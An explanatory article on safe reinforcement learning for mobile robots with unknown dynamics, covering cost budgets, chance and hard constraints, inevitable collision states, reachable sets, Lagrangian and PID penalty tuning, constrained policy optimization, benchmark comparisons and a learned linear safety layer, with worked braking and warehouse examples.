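# Safe reinforcement learning for robots with unknown dynamics: reachable sets, unsafe regions and the cost in reward

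## Learning to move without collisions when the equations of motion are unknown

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how a machine can learn a task by trial and error without breaking certain rules while it learns. For a mobile robot, the rule is usually that it must not hit anything. Often nobody has accurate equations for how the robot moves, so an engineer cannot calculate in advance where a command will take it. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a robot carrying a load with an unspecified mass distribution. The same motor command then moves the robot differently from how the engineer planned.

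In reinforcement learning, an *agent* (here, the program that controls the robot) acts in an *environment* at discrete time steps. The *state* describes the situation at one step; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists location, speed and direction as typical parts of it. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do, such as accelerating, braking or rotating an arm. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when the task is going well. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. In current robotics, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters.

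The aim is a policy with a high total reward. *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) gives the usual definition of that total, the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Robot tasks usually consist of *episodes*. Each episode is one attempt, which begins from a fresh starting state and ends when the robot reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time.

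Safety means something different in training and in deployment. During training, the policy changes from episode to episode and the agent has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, whereas the policy is finished by the time it is deployed. Engineers often train in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and then move the finished policy to the robot. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, with no further training on the hardware. The approach depends on a simulator that reproduces the robot's motion closely enough. If the robot learns on its own hardware, it has to avoid collisions from the first episode, when the policy is close to random.

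### What is unknown, and what usually is not

A standard way to write a robot's motion is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $w_t$ a noise term that covers things like gusts of wind, and $f$ the *dynamics*, the rule that turns one state and action into the next state. The dynamics are a *black box* when people can record or simulate the motion but have no equations for $f$ to give to the method.

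Ordinary reinforcement learning does not need the equations of motion $f$, only samples that each contain a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Not knowing $f$ becomes a problem when the agent must also be safe, because an agent that learns only from samples has to crash to learn that an action causes a crash. To rule out the action beforehand, a method needs another way to predict the action's outcome.

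Brunke and colleagues point out that the dynamics, the task's cost function and the safety constraints may each be unknown at the start. Most work on robots assumes that some of these are known. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) treats the dynamics $f$ as a black box, but assumes that the robot senses every obstacle instantly and accurately, that obstacles stand still within an episode, and that the noise stays within a known bounded set $W$. It also assumes that the robot can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps and stay stopped, and that the method has an upper bound on how sharply the next state can change with the current state and action (the Lipschitz constant).

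*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) makes no smoothness assumption about the dynamics and treats the reward as unknown too. However, its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it assumes that the function marking a state as safe or unsafe is known.

Brunke and colleagues say that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes an extreme case, a model in which the next state could be any state. This model fits every possible recording, but it cannot be used to certify any action as safe because every action might lead to a crash. In this literature, "unknown dynamics" therefore means that the equations are unknown but there are some limits on how surprising the dynamics can be.

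### Three constraints that sound alike

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to define safety mathematically, and three matter most here. In all three, $F$ is the *unsafe set*, the states that count as failure, such as those in which the robot overlaps an obstacle.

A *cost budget* limits an average. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and requires that its expected total over an episode of $H$ steps stay below a threshold $\xi$:

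$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi$$

The subscript $\pi$ means that the robot follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for the cost. Researchers call a reinforcement learning problem with such a budget a constrained Markov decision process.

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode contains any failure at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le H\right) \le \delta$$

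A *hard constraint* permits no failure at any step, whatever the noise does within its known bounds:

$$s_t \notin F \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0 \text{ and all } w_0, w_1, \dots \in W$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states the hard constraint as a probability instead, requiring the chance of never failing to equal 1. Hsu and colleagues note that a chance constraint with $\delta = 0$ is equivalent to the worst-case version if the noise distribution covers all of $W$.

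Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by a short route or a long one. The short route has a damp patch where, in one run out of a hundred, the wheels slip and the robot hits a rack, which ends the episode. The cost of a collision is 1 and the budget is 0.05. A policy that always takes the short route has an expected cost of at most 0.01, which is within the budget, but it violates the hard constraint because the robot sometimes hits the rack. It meets the chance constraint for $\delta = 0.05$ but not for $\delta = 0.001$. Oh and colleagues object to cost budgets in safety-critical work because they control a statistic and generally leave room for failures on individual runs.

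Discounting widens the gap. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and a budget of 0.2, a policy that drives into a wall at step 200 of every episode is still within budget, because its discounted cost is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13.

A budget can still stand in for a chance constraint if the designer sets it up for that purpose. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that makes this work:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t\right) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\text{number of steps with } s_t \in F\right]$$

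Every failed run contains at least one failed step, so the expected count of failed steps can never be smaller than the failure probability. If the undiscounted expected count stays below $\delta$, so does the probability. The reverse does not hold. A robot that gets wedged against an obstacle for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5, so a budget of 0.01 on the expected count would exclude it. Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

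Budgets are popular because costs add up over time in the same way as rewards, so algorithms built for rewards need little change. Ma and colleagues stress that the requirement to stay safe throughout a run does not add up like this, so the standard algorithms need an additive substitute for it before they apply.

A stated failure probability also needs a time span. Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic constraint for each time step, while the formula above covers a whole episode. If a robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each step and the steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a failure only about 37% of the time.

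Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable, but much less so for cars, where the dangerous events are the rare ones that a statistical assessment tends to miss. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves soft constraints, which a policy may break under a penalty, for exploration in simulation, for preferences, and for violations from which the system can recover, such as briefly going slightly too fast. It recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that they require accurate models and some tolerance for lost performance.

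A hard constraint rules out crashes only if its assumptions hold. When a method enforces such a constraint, a crash means that some assumption was wrong, perhaps because a gust exceeded the bound, whereas under a chance constraint crashes can happen even if every assumption is correct. The hard constraint is much better for an engineer, but it makes safety depend entirely on the assumptions.

### A robot that has not hit the wall yet

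The budget and the chance constraint, as written above, ignore collisions after step $H$, so an episode can end without a collision but in a state from which momentum makes one certain. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, explains this with a point mass on a line. Here, the same model represents a robot that moves toward a wall at 2 m/s and can decelerate by at most 1 m/s². The robot needs $v^2/2$ meters to stop from speed $v$, so stopping from 2 m/s takes 2 meters and 2 seconds.

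When the robot is 1 meter from the wall, it isn't touching anything. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall about 0.59 seconds later at 1.4 m/s. Weaker braking makes the impact harder.

A one-step safety check computes the robot's next position before each action and permits the action if that position is free. Suppose a robot heading for a wall moves about 0.2 meters in each 0.1-second step. It passes the check at 1 meter from the wall and, if it keeps its speed, again at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 meters. The check rejects the motion only when less than 0.2 meters remain, and a robot that starts to brake there hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s. To avoid the collision, it would have had to start braking at least 1.8 meters earlier.

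Let $d$ be the gap to the wall and $v$ the speed toward it. The unsafe set contains the states with $d < 0$, where the robot overlaps the wall. An *inevitable collision state* is outside the unsafe set, but every available action sequence leads into it. Fraichard and Asama (2004) introduced the idea in *Inevitable collision states* and concluded that a robot should never be in such a state. (LaValle's region of inevitable collision also includes the obstacle itself, which the definition here leaves out.) In the example, these are the states with $0 \le d < v^2/2$ and the robot moving toward the wall. They form a strip in front of the wall that is 0.5 meters wide at 1 m/s, 2 meters at 2 m/s and 8 meters at 4 m/s. For a slow robot, the strip is so narrow that checking the current position is nearly enough.

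The *maximal safe set* is the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the robot forever without failure. Ignoring noise, it contains every state except the unsafe set and the inevitable collision states. Smaller safe sets are easy to find. Hsu and colleagues mention the set of all collision-free positions with the robot at rest. A robot can stay in that set indefinitely by never moving, but then it does no useful work. The difficulty is finding a safe set large enough to work in.

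Reachable sets are about where motion leads, and they come in two directions. The *forward reachable set*, usually just called the reachable set, starts from the robot. It contains all states the robot could be in at step $k$, given its possible starting states $S_0$, its planned actions and the bounded noise:

$$R_k = \{\, s_k : s_{j+1} = f(s_j,a_j) + w_j,\; s_0 \in S_0,\; w_j \in W,\; j = 0,\dots,k-1 \,\}$$

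Suppose that noise can shift the braking robot by up to 1 centimeter per step. If the robot starts 1 meter from the wall, the gap after one step of full braking is between 0.795 and 0.815 meters. The uncertainty grows with each step and reaches 20 centimeters in each direction after the 20 steps of a full stop. A robot that starts to brake 2.1 meters from the wall would stop 10 centimeters short of it without noise, but its final reachable set extends 10 centimeters into the wall. It has to start braking at 2.2 meters to rule out a collision under every noise sequence. In most runs it would not need the extra distance, because 20 shifts rarely all go the same way.

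For a given time horizon, the *backward reachable set* contains the states from which the robot ends up in the unsafe set under the worst noise, even with the best possible control. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this the *effective* unsafe set, which a controller must avoid as well as the *actual* unsafe set, the collisions. The backward set does not depend on a particular plan, because its definition already covers everything the robot could try. The forward reachable set is computed for one plan, so if it overlaps an obstacle, a different plan may still be safe.

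Bansal and colleagues use "set" for failure at exactly the end of the horizon and "tube" for failure at any time within it. Avoiding collisions requires the tube, with a long enough horizon. The robot 1 meter from the wall can no longer avoid hitting it but can delay contact for 0.59 seconds, so a tube with a horizon of half a second does not contain that state. For speeds up to 2 m/s, the horizon has to be 2 seconds. A tube can still miss collisions if they are checked only at the time steps. At 2 m/s the robot moves 20 centimeters between steps, enough to pass through a thin post without overlapping it at any step. Hsu and colleagues caution that users of discrete-time models must also check safety between steps.

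A *failsafe maneuver* is an action sequence that ends in a state where the robot can stay safely. For a ground robot, this usually means braking to a stop. Selim and colleagues mention loiter circles as the equivalent for aircraft, which cannot stand still. The one-step check can be repaired by permitting an action only if the failsafe maneuver would still end without a collision afterwards. Without noise, the robot moving at 2 m/s may keep its speed for another 0.1 seconds only if the gap is at least 2.2 meters, because it travels 0.2 meters in that time and then needs 2 meters to stop. If the gap is smaller, the robot brakes, which the previous check has already found to be safe. As long as the robot begins in a state from which it can stop safely, the same argument applies at every step. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this approach has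 the advantage of not requiring the maximal safe set to be computed.

On a line with one wall, the maximal safe set is exactly the set of states from which full braking prevents a collision, because if full braking fails, no other action can succeed. In the plane, as LaValle points out, a robot can also swerve around a small obstacle, so a check based only on braking rejects some safe actions. This is *conservatism*, and replacing the maximal safe set with something simpler usually causes it.

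LaValle writes that no practical way exists to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, so there is little choice but to approximate it. He illustrates the difficulty with a small airplane that enters a winding cave. If no corridor has room to turn or a way out, a collision is inevitable from every state inside, even though it may be far away, and from every state outside where the plane cannot avoid flying in. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations of the inevitable collision states are either overly conservative or fail to give proper guarantees. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of direct numerical computation at about six continuous state variables, even with a model of the dynamics.

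A more basic obstacle with black-box dynamics is that the robot's deceleration is unknown. Every number in the braking example depends on the assumed value of 1 m/s². If the floor is slippery and the robot manages only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 meters to stop, and a check based on the assumed value lets it start braking half a meter too late. Without the equations, a method has to learn the deceleration from recorded motion or from trials.

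### Where a constraint can enter

One way to discourage collisions is through the *objective*, the quantity that training maximizes. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, or track collisions separately and set a limit on them, as constrained policy optimization does. The robot then carries out the policy's actions without a separate safety check. The policy becomes safer as training proceeds, but in the usual online form it has to experience collisions before it can learn to avoid them. Selim and colleagues conclude that such methods can make an agent prefer safe actions but do not guarantee safety during training or deployment.

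The constraint can also apply to the action. A *safety layer*, also called a safety filter, sits between the policy and the robot, checks each action or plan and changes the unsafe ones. The failsafe check above is a simple example. A *backup policy*, a cautious controller that takes over when the learner proposes something unsafe, serves the same purpose. The policy behind the layer can be untrained or even random. Selim and colleagues start training from random network weights with the layer already running. Their layer predicts the motion using reachable sets represented as zonotopes, which are convex symmetric shapes that require little computation. The robot's safety depends on that prediction.

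The third place is a *learned value*. Instead of predicting one plan at a time, an algorithm can learn a function that gives, for any state, the smallest safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. *CrossSafe* (2026) writes this *safety value* as

$$V(s) = \sup_\pi \inf_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

where $h$ is the current margin, negative in the unsafe set. Take the gap to the wall as the margin. In a model where the robot would simply pass through the wall, the braking robot 3 meters away has a safety value of 3 − 2 = +1 meter, and 1 meter away it has 1 − 2 = −1. The sign shows whether the robot can still avoid the wall, which neither the current gap nor the next one does. The function satisfies a recursion called the safety Bellman equation, and this makes it possible to estimate the values from recorded or simulated motion without equations for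 $f$. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters based on such neural network estimates come with no guarantee of their own.

Some designs use more than one of these places. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider cars that swerve around a sudden obstacle on a slippery road. Checking the current distance fails here for the same reason as in the braking example, and the car may also skid. They combine the distance to the obstacle and chassis stability into one margin, learn a safety value for it from recordings of extreme driving, and use that value as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process.

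## Penalties and cost budgets

A fixed penalty for each collision is the simplest way to include safety in the objective. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified reward, and the main difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery by the short route and 8 by the long route, which takes longer. A crash earns nothing and incurs a penalty of $P$ points. The robot crashes on the short route once in a hundred runs, so that route earns $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01P = 9.9 - 0.01P$ points on average. If the robot never crashes on the long route, that route is better only when $P$ is above 190. This threshold depends on the rewards as well as on how dangerous the damp patch is. With the same danger, it would fall to 10 if the long route earned 9.8 points instead of 8, and rise to 1,900 if the designer multiplied all the original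 rewards by ten.

A very large penalty can keep the robot from learning to drive. Early in training, the robot might crash in half of its attempts even on the long route. With $P = 200$, these attempts earn $0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 200 = -96$ points on average, while a robot that stands still gets 0, so training pushes the policy toward standing still. No fixed penalty works both early in training and later, because the robot early in training gains from moving only if $P$ is below 8, while the trained robot takes the long route only if $P$ is above 190.

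*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similarly narrow range of workable penalty coefficients for a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle wider than its permitted area. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred very high safety costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### The 2018 reward-shaping trial

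A designer can also apply the penalty before a collision, when the robot enters a band along the wall. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested this form of *reward shaping* in four simulated tasks in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. In two, a ball follows a moving target on a line or inside a cube. In the other two, a spaceship uses thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its region or the spaceship's bow touches a wall.

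The penalty was on the same scale as the reward. It was 1 for the ball, which earns at most 1 per step, and 1,000 for the spaceship, which earns 1,000 at the target. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalty band, from 0.08 to 0.23, in spaces about 1 unit across. They trained ten times per width with different random seeds, and after every training episode they ran an evaluation episode to see whether it ended in a violation.

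At every width of the penalty band, a significant share of the evaluation episodes had violations, and these neither rose nor fell consistently as the band grew. The best width differed from task to task. Even at its best width, reward shaping helped only the ball, while the spaceship's returns were highly negative and worse than with no penalty.

Dalal and colleagues tested only one penalty size per task, as a baseline for their own method, a learned safety layer. A better-tuned penalty might have done better, but the trial shows that a plausible one can fail even in very simple tasks.

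### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses a cost budget $\xi$ instead of a penalty:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \xi$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The budget has a meaning of its own, such as one crash in 200 runs, and it stays the same if someone rescales the rewards. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

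$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \xi\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of cost, and the algorithm adjusts it during training. It runs the current policy for some episodes, estimates $J_C$, and then updates the policy parameters $\theta$ and the multiplier:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\bigl(\nabla J(\pi_k) - \lambda_k \nabla J_C(\pi_k)\bigr)$$

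$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k) - \xi)\bigr)$$

The step sizes $\eta$ and $K_I$ are small positive numbers. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline, combines this rule with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular learning algorithm.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 0.005 crashes per run. The right multiplier is 190, which makes the two routes equally good. The best policy within the budget deliberately accepts some crashes by taking the short route in half of the runs, and it earns 8.95 points on average.

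The multiplier starts at 0, so at first the robot always takes the short route and is over budget by 0.005. With $K_I = 1{,}000$, the multiplier rises by 5 per update and takes 38 updates to reach 190. The policy takes time to change, so the multiplier keeps rising past 190 while the robot still favors the short route. The robot then switches almost entirely to the long route, the cost drops below the budget, and the multiplier starts to fall. By the time the robot returns to the short route, the multiplier is too low, and the cycle repeats.

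*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these oscillations with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call *integral control*. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks only when the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Oscillations or slow-settling overshoot appeared in most environments of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A larger integral gain, $K_I$, removed the oscillations but also lowered the reward, because the multiplier then swung between extremes.

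Their remedy is PID control, a standard technique in industry that adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one:

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\bigr)$$

The term $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - \xi$ is the current violation, so the penalty responds immediately when the cost rises or falls. $I_k$ is the running sum of violations, which the algorithm keeps from going below zero. $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell, and it raises the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

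The proportional term works like friction. For a simplified problem in continuous time with the constraint $g(\theta) = 0$, Stooke and colleagues derive

$$\ddot\theta + \bigl(A + K_P \nabla g \nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\dot\theta + K_I\, g\, \nabla g = 0$$

This is the equation of an oscillator. The matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the constraint, provides the natural damping, and the proportional term can only add more damping. In the experiments, PID control greatly reduced the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of $K_I$.

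They also addressed the scale problem from the warehouse example, where multiplying the reward by ten means multiplying the penalty by ten, by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. The learning curves were then nearly identical for rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

To reduce the oscillations, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates disturbances, and shows that the plain and PID rules are special cases of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a network to set a different multiplier for each state makes the oscillations worse, partly because the network can penalize safe areas near a hazard.

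### Constrained policy optimization

A Lagrangian method may only meet the budget at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to meet it too. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next, but calculates a new one each time. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

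$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le \xi, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The *advantage* $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ measures how much more return action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy's average action there, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ does the same for cost. Both expectations use the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits, so the algorithm can estimate the new policy's reward and cost before the robot tries it.

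These estimates are accurate only for small changes to the policy, because a different policy soon leads the robot to different states. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy within a *trust region* around the old one by limiting the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an exact update of this kind satisfies

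$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le \xi + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.07. A stricter update in the same paper would guarantee the budget itself, but its steps are too small to be practical.

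The practical algorithm also only approximates this update. It replaces the reward and the cost with linear functions of the parameters, estimates their slopes from a limited number of episodes, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If no step in the trust region would bring the policy back within budget, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. Even an exact guarantee would limit only the average cost.

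In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, while a method with a gradually updated multiplier often overshot or undershot it. With the second method, for example, the four-legged robot went far over the limit when it learned to run, because running raised the cost faster than the multiplier increased. But Stooke and colleagues mention a 2019 study on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

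### Results on 2026 benchmarks

The usual test today is Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced as a successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot receives a reward for reaching goals and a cost for entering hazards. Most studies limit the total cost to 25 per episode. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, a robot can spend 25 steps of every episode in hazards and still count as safe.

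In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. Their method, also called CSPO, adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over budget. The table gives return and cost near the end of training on the four navigation tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 23.79 / 23.7 |
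| CarGoal | 27.70 / 26.8 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.05 / 24.1 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| CarButton | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

CPO exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks despite its guarantee. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two of these, and on four of all nine tasks. PID control usually stayed near the limit but earned very little reward, which is surprising given the 2020 results.

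Tuning may explain part of this. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) changed one PPO setting unrelated to safety in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three difficulty levels. On one task, the change raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and PID from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had scored higher. Rankings from any one benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

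CRAX also includes a fixed-penalty method, which subtracts the cost from the reward. With ten seeds per task, this method met the cost limit of 25 on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level but only two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven tasks at the easiest level and all eight at the hardest, but it earned the highest reward among safe methods in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the budget, PPO-Lagrangian lost much more reward with a budget 10 lower than it gained with one 10 higher.

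The two studies seem to disagree about PID control during training. Tomilin and colleagues found that PID control exceeded the budget by a smaller total than PPO-Lagrangian on every easiest-level task where either method went over. Belouadah and colleagues counted more violations with PID control on seven of nine tasks, though it also returned to the budget sooner on seven of nine. These findings can both be true if PID control replaces a few large overruns with many small ones.

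Average cost also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. On a simulated car task, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of 16.75 for CPO during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more. PID control had a lower average of 13.72, but the worst one percent of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 73 for CPO.

Newer papers report better results. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5% on two navigation tasks, with returns close to those of the best competing methods.

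### What the methods need, and what they cannot avoid

The best argument for penalties and budgets is that, given a cost signal, they need no bound on the noise, no Lipschitz constant and no backup controller. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, note that most methods that intervene in the robot's actions require stronger assumptions about the environment, such as smoothness. Budgets also work for complicated robots. The humanoid in CRAX has 17 action dimensions and 376 observed quantities, while direct numerical computation of safe sets is limited to about six state variables.

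Cost budgets can also handle inevitable collisions. The expected total cost includes future collisions, so training also discourages an action that makes a crash two seconds later unavoidable. A robot can learn to brake in time without anyone calculating its stopping distance. If the cost is 1 on the first entry into the unsafe set and 0 afterwards, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of failure, as Wagener and colleagues show in their version of the problem. A robot that stays wedged against an obstacle for 50 time steps then counts as one failure instead of 50.

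But the robot still has to learn from its own crashes. Dalal and colleagues point out that this is true even with a carefully shaped reward, because the agent must violate the constraint often enough for the penalty to influence its earlier decisions. In CRAX, all four methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues examined clearly exceeded the limit on two navigation tasks, since the agent first had to discover which behavior was unsafe. Each run took 500 million steps. For the simplest robot, at 0.008 seconds per step, that is about 46 days of continuous movement, which is practical in a simulator but which few physical robots would survive.

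Very low failure rates are also difficult to enforce because most updates contain no failures. Suppose a policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes and each update uses 20 episodes. Then about 499 of 500 updates contain no crash, so their estimated crash cost is zero. The multiplier falls after each of them, even if the limit is one crash in a million episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter, and adds that physical systems often still need safeguards in both training and deployment.

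## Learned safety signals and backup policies

A safety layer can learn to predict one measured quantity, such as the distance to the nearest wall, instead of the robot's whole state. It can also estimate how likely a crash is if the robot takes a given action and a backup policy then takes over. Neither approach needs equations of motion or a computed reachable set.

### The linear safety layer

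Dalal and colleagues use the term *safety signal* for a measured quantity that has to stay below a limit $C$. For a robot avoiding a wall, the signal can be any number that rises as the robot gets closer to the wall. Selim and colleagues refer to Dalal's method as SECAS in their 2022 comparison.

The layer predicts the signal one step ahead:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $c(s)$ is the current signal, $s'$ is the next state, and $g(s)$ contains one number for each component of the action $a$, measuring how strongly that component raises the signal. A neural network computes $g$ from the state, so the prediction is linear in the action but can depend nonlinearly on the state.

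To train the network, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and minimized the squared prediction error. Ten hidden neurons were enough. Varied data mattered more than accurate predictions. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted better but the safety layer protected less well.

When the policy proposes an action $\hat a$, the layer looks for the closest action that keeps the predicted signal within the limit:

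$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that usually needs an iterative solver. With only one active constraint, it has an exact solution:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top \hat a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = \hat a - \lambda\, g(s)$$

Suppose the signal is 0.7, the limit is 0.9, $g = (0.4, 0)$, and the policy proposes the action $(1, 0.5)$. The predicted signal is $0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1$, which is 0.2 above the limit. The multiplier is $\lambda = 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25$, and the corrected action is $(1, 0.5) - 1.25 \times (0.4, 0) = (0.5, 0.5)$. This brings the predicted signal to 0.9. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the signal.

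Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on the same ball and spaceship tasks as reward shaping. They set the limits so that the layer began to correct actions when the ball was 0.1 from the boundary or the spaceship was 0.05 from it. With the layer, no violations occurred in any of the four tasks with any of the ten seeds.

The layer also improved learning. Returns on the ball tasks were highest with the layer, and the spaceship learned to reach its target only when the layer was used. Without it, most early episodes ended at a wall before the spaceship had found the target. But in the ball tasks, the target always appeared at least 0.2 from the boundary, so the layer never blocked the most rewarding positions. A task with its best reward next to the boundary would be a harder test.

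The count of zero violations also excludes the initial 1,000 random episodes, which ended whenever the object left its region. Dalal and colleagues suggest that an operator could instead use existing logs from a system controlled by humans or older software.

### One wall at a time and one step ahead

The exact solution assumes that at most one constraint is active. Suppose a robot drives diagonally into a corner, with a signal of 0.7 and a limit of 0.9 for each wall. Each unit of the action's first component raises the first wall's signal by 0.4, and the second component has the same effect on the second wall's signal. If the policy outputs (1, 1), the formula gives a multiplier of 1.25 for each wall but corrects for only one of them. The result might be (0.5, 1), which still raises the second signal to 1.1, above the limit. The full quadratic program would return (0.5, 0.5).

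In the 2018 experiments by Dalal and colleagues, corners, where several constraints meet, caused no trouble. For such cases, they suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single safety signal, and preliminary tests of this on the simplest task gave similar results. A solver that handles several constraints at once would also work, but would require more computation.

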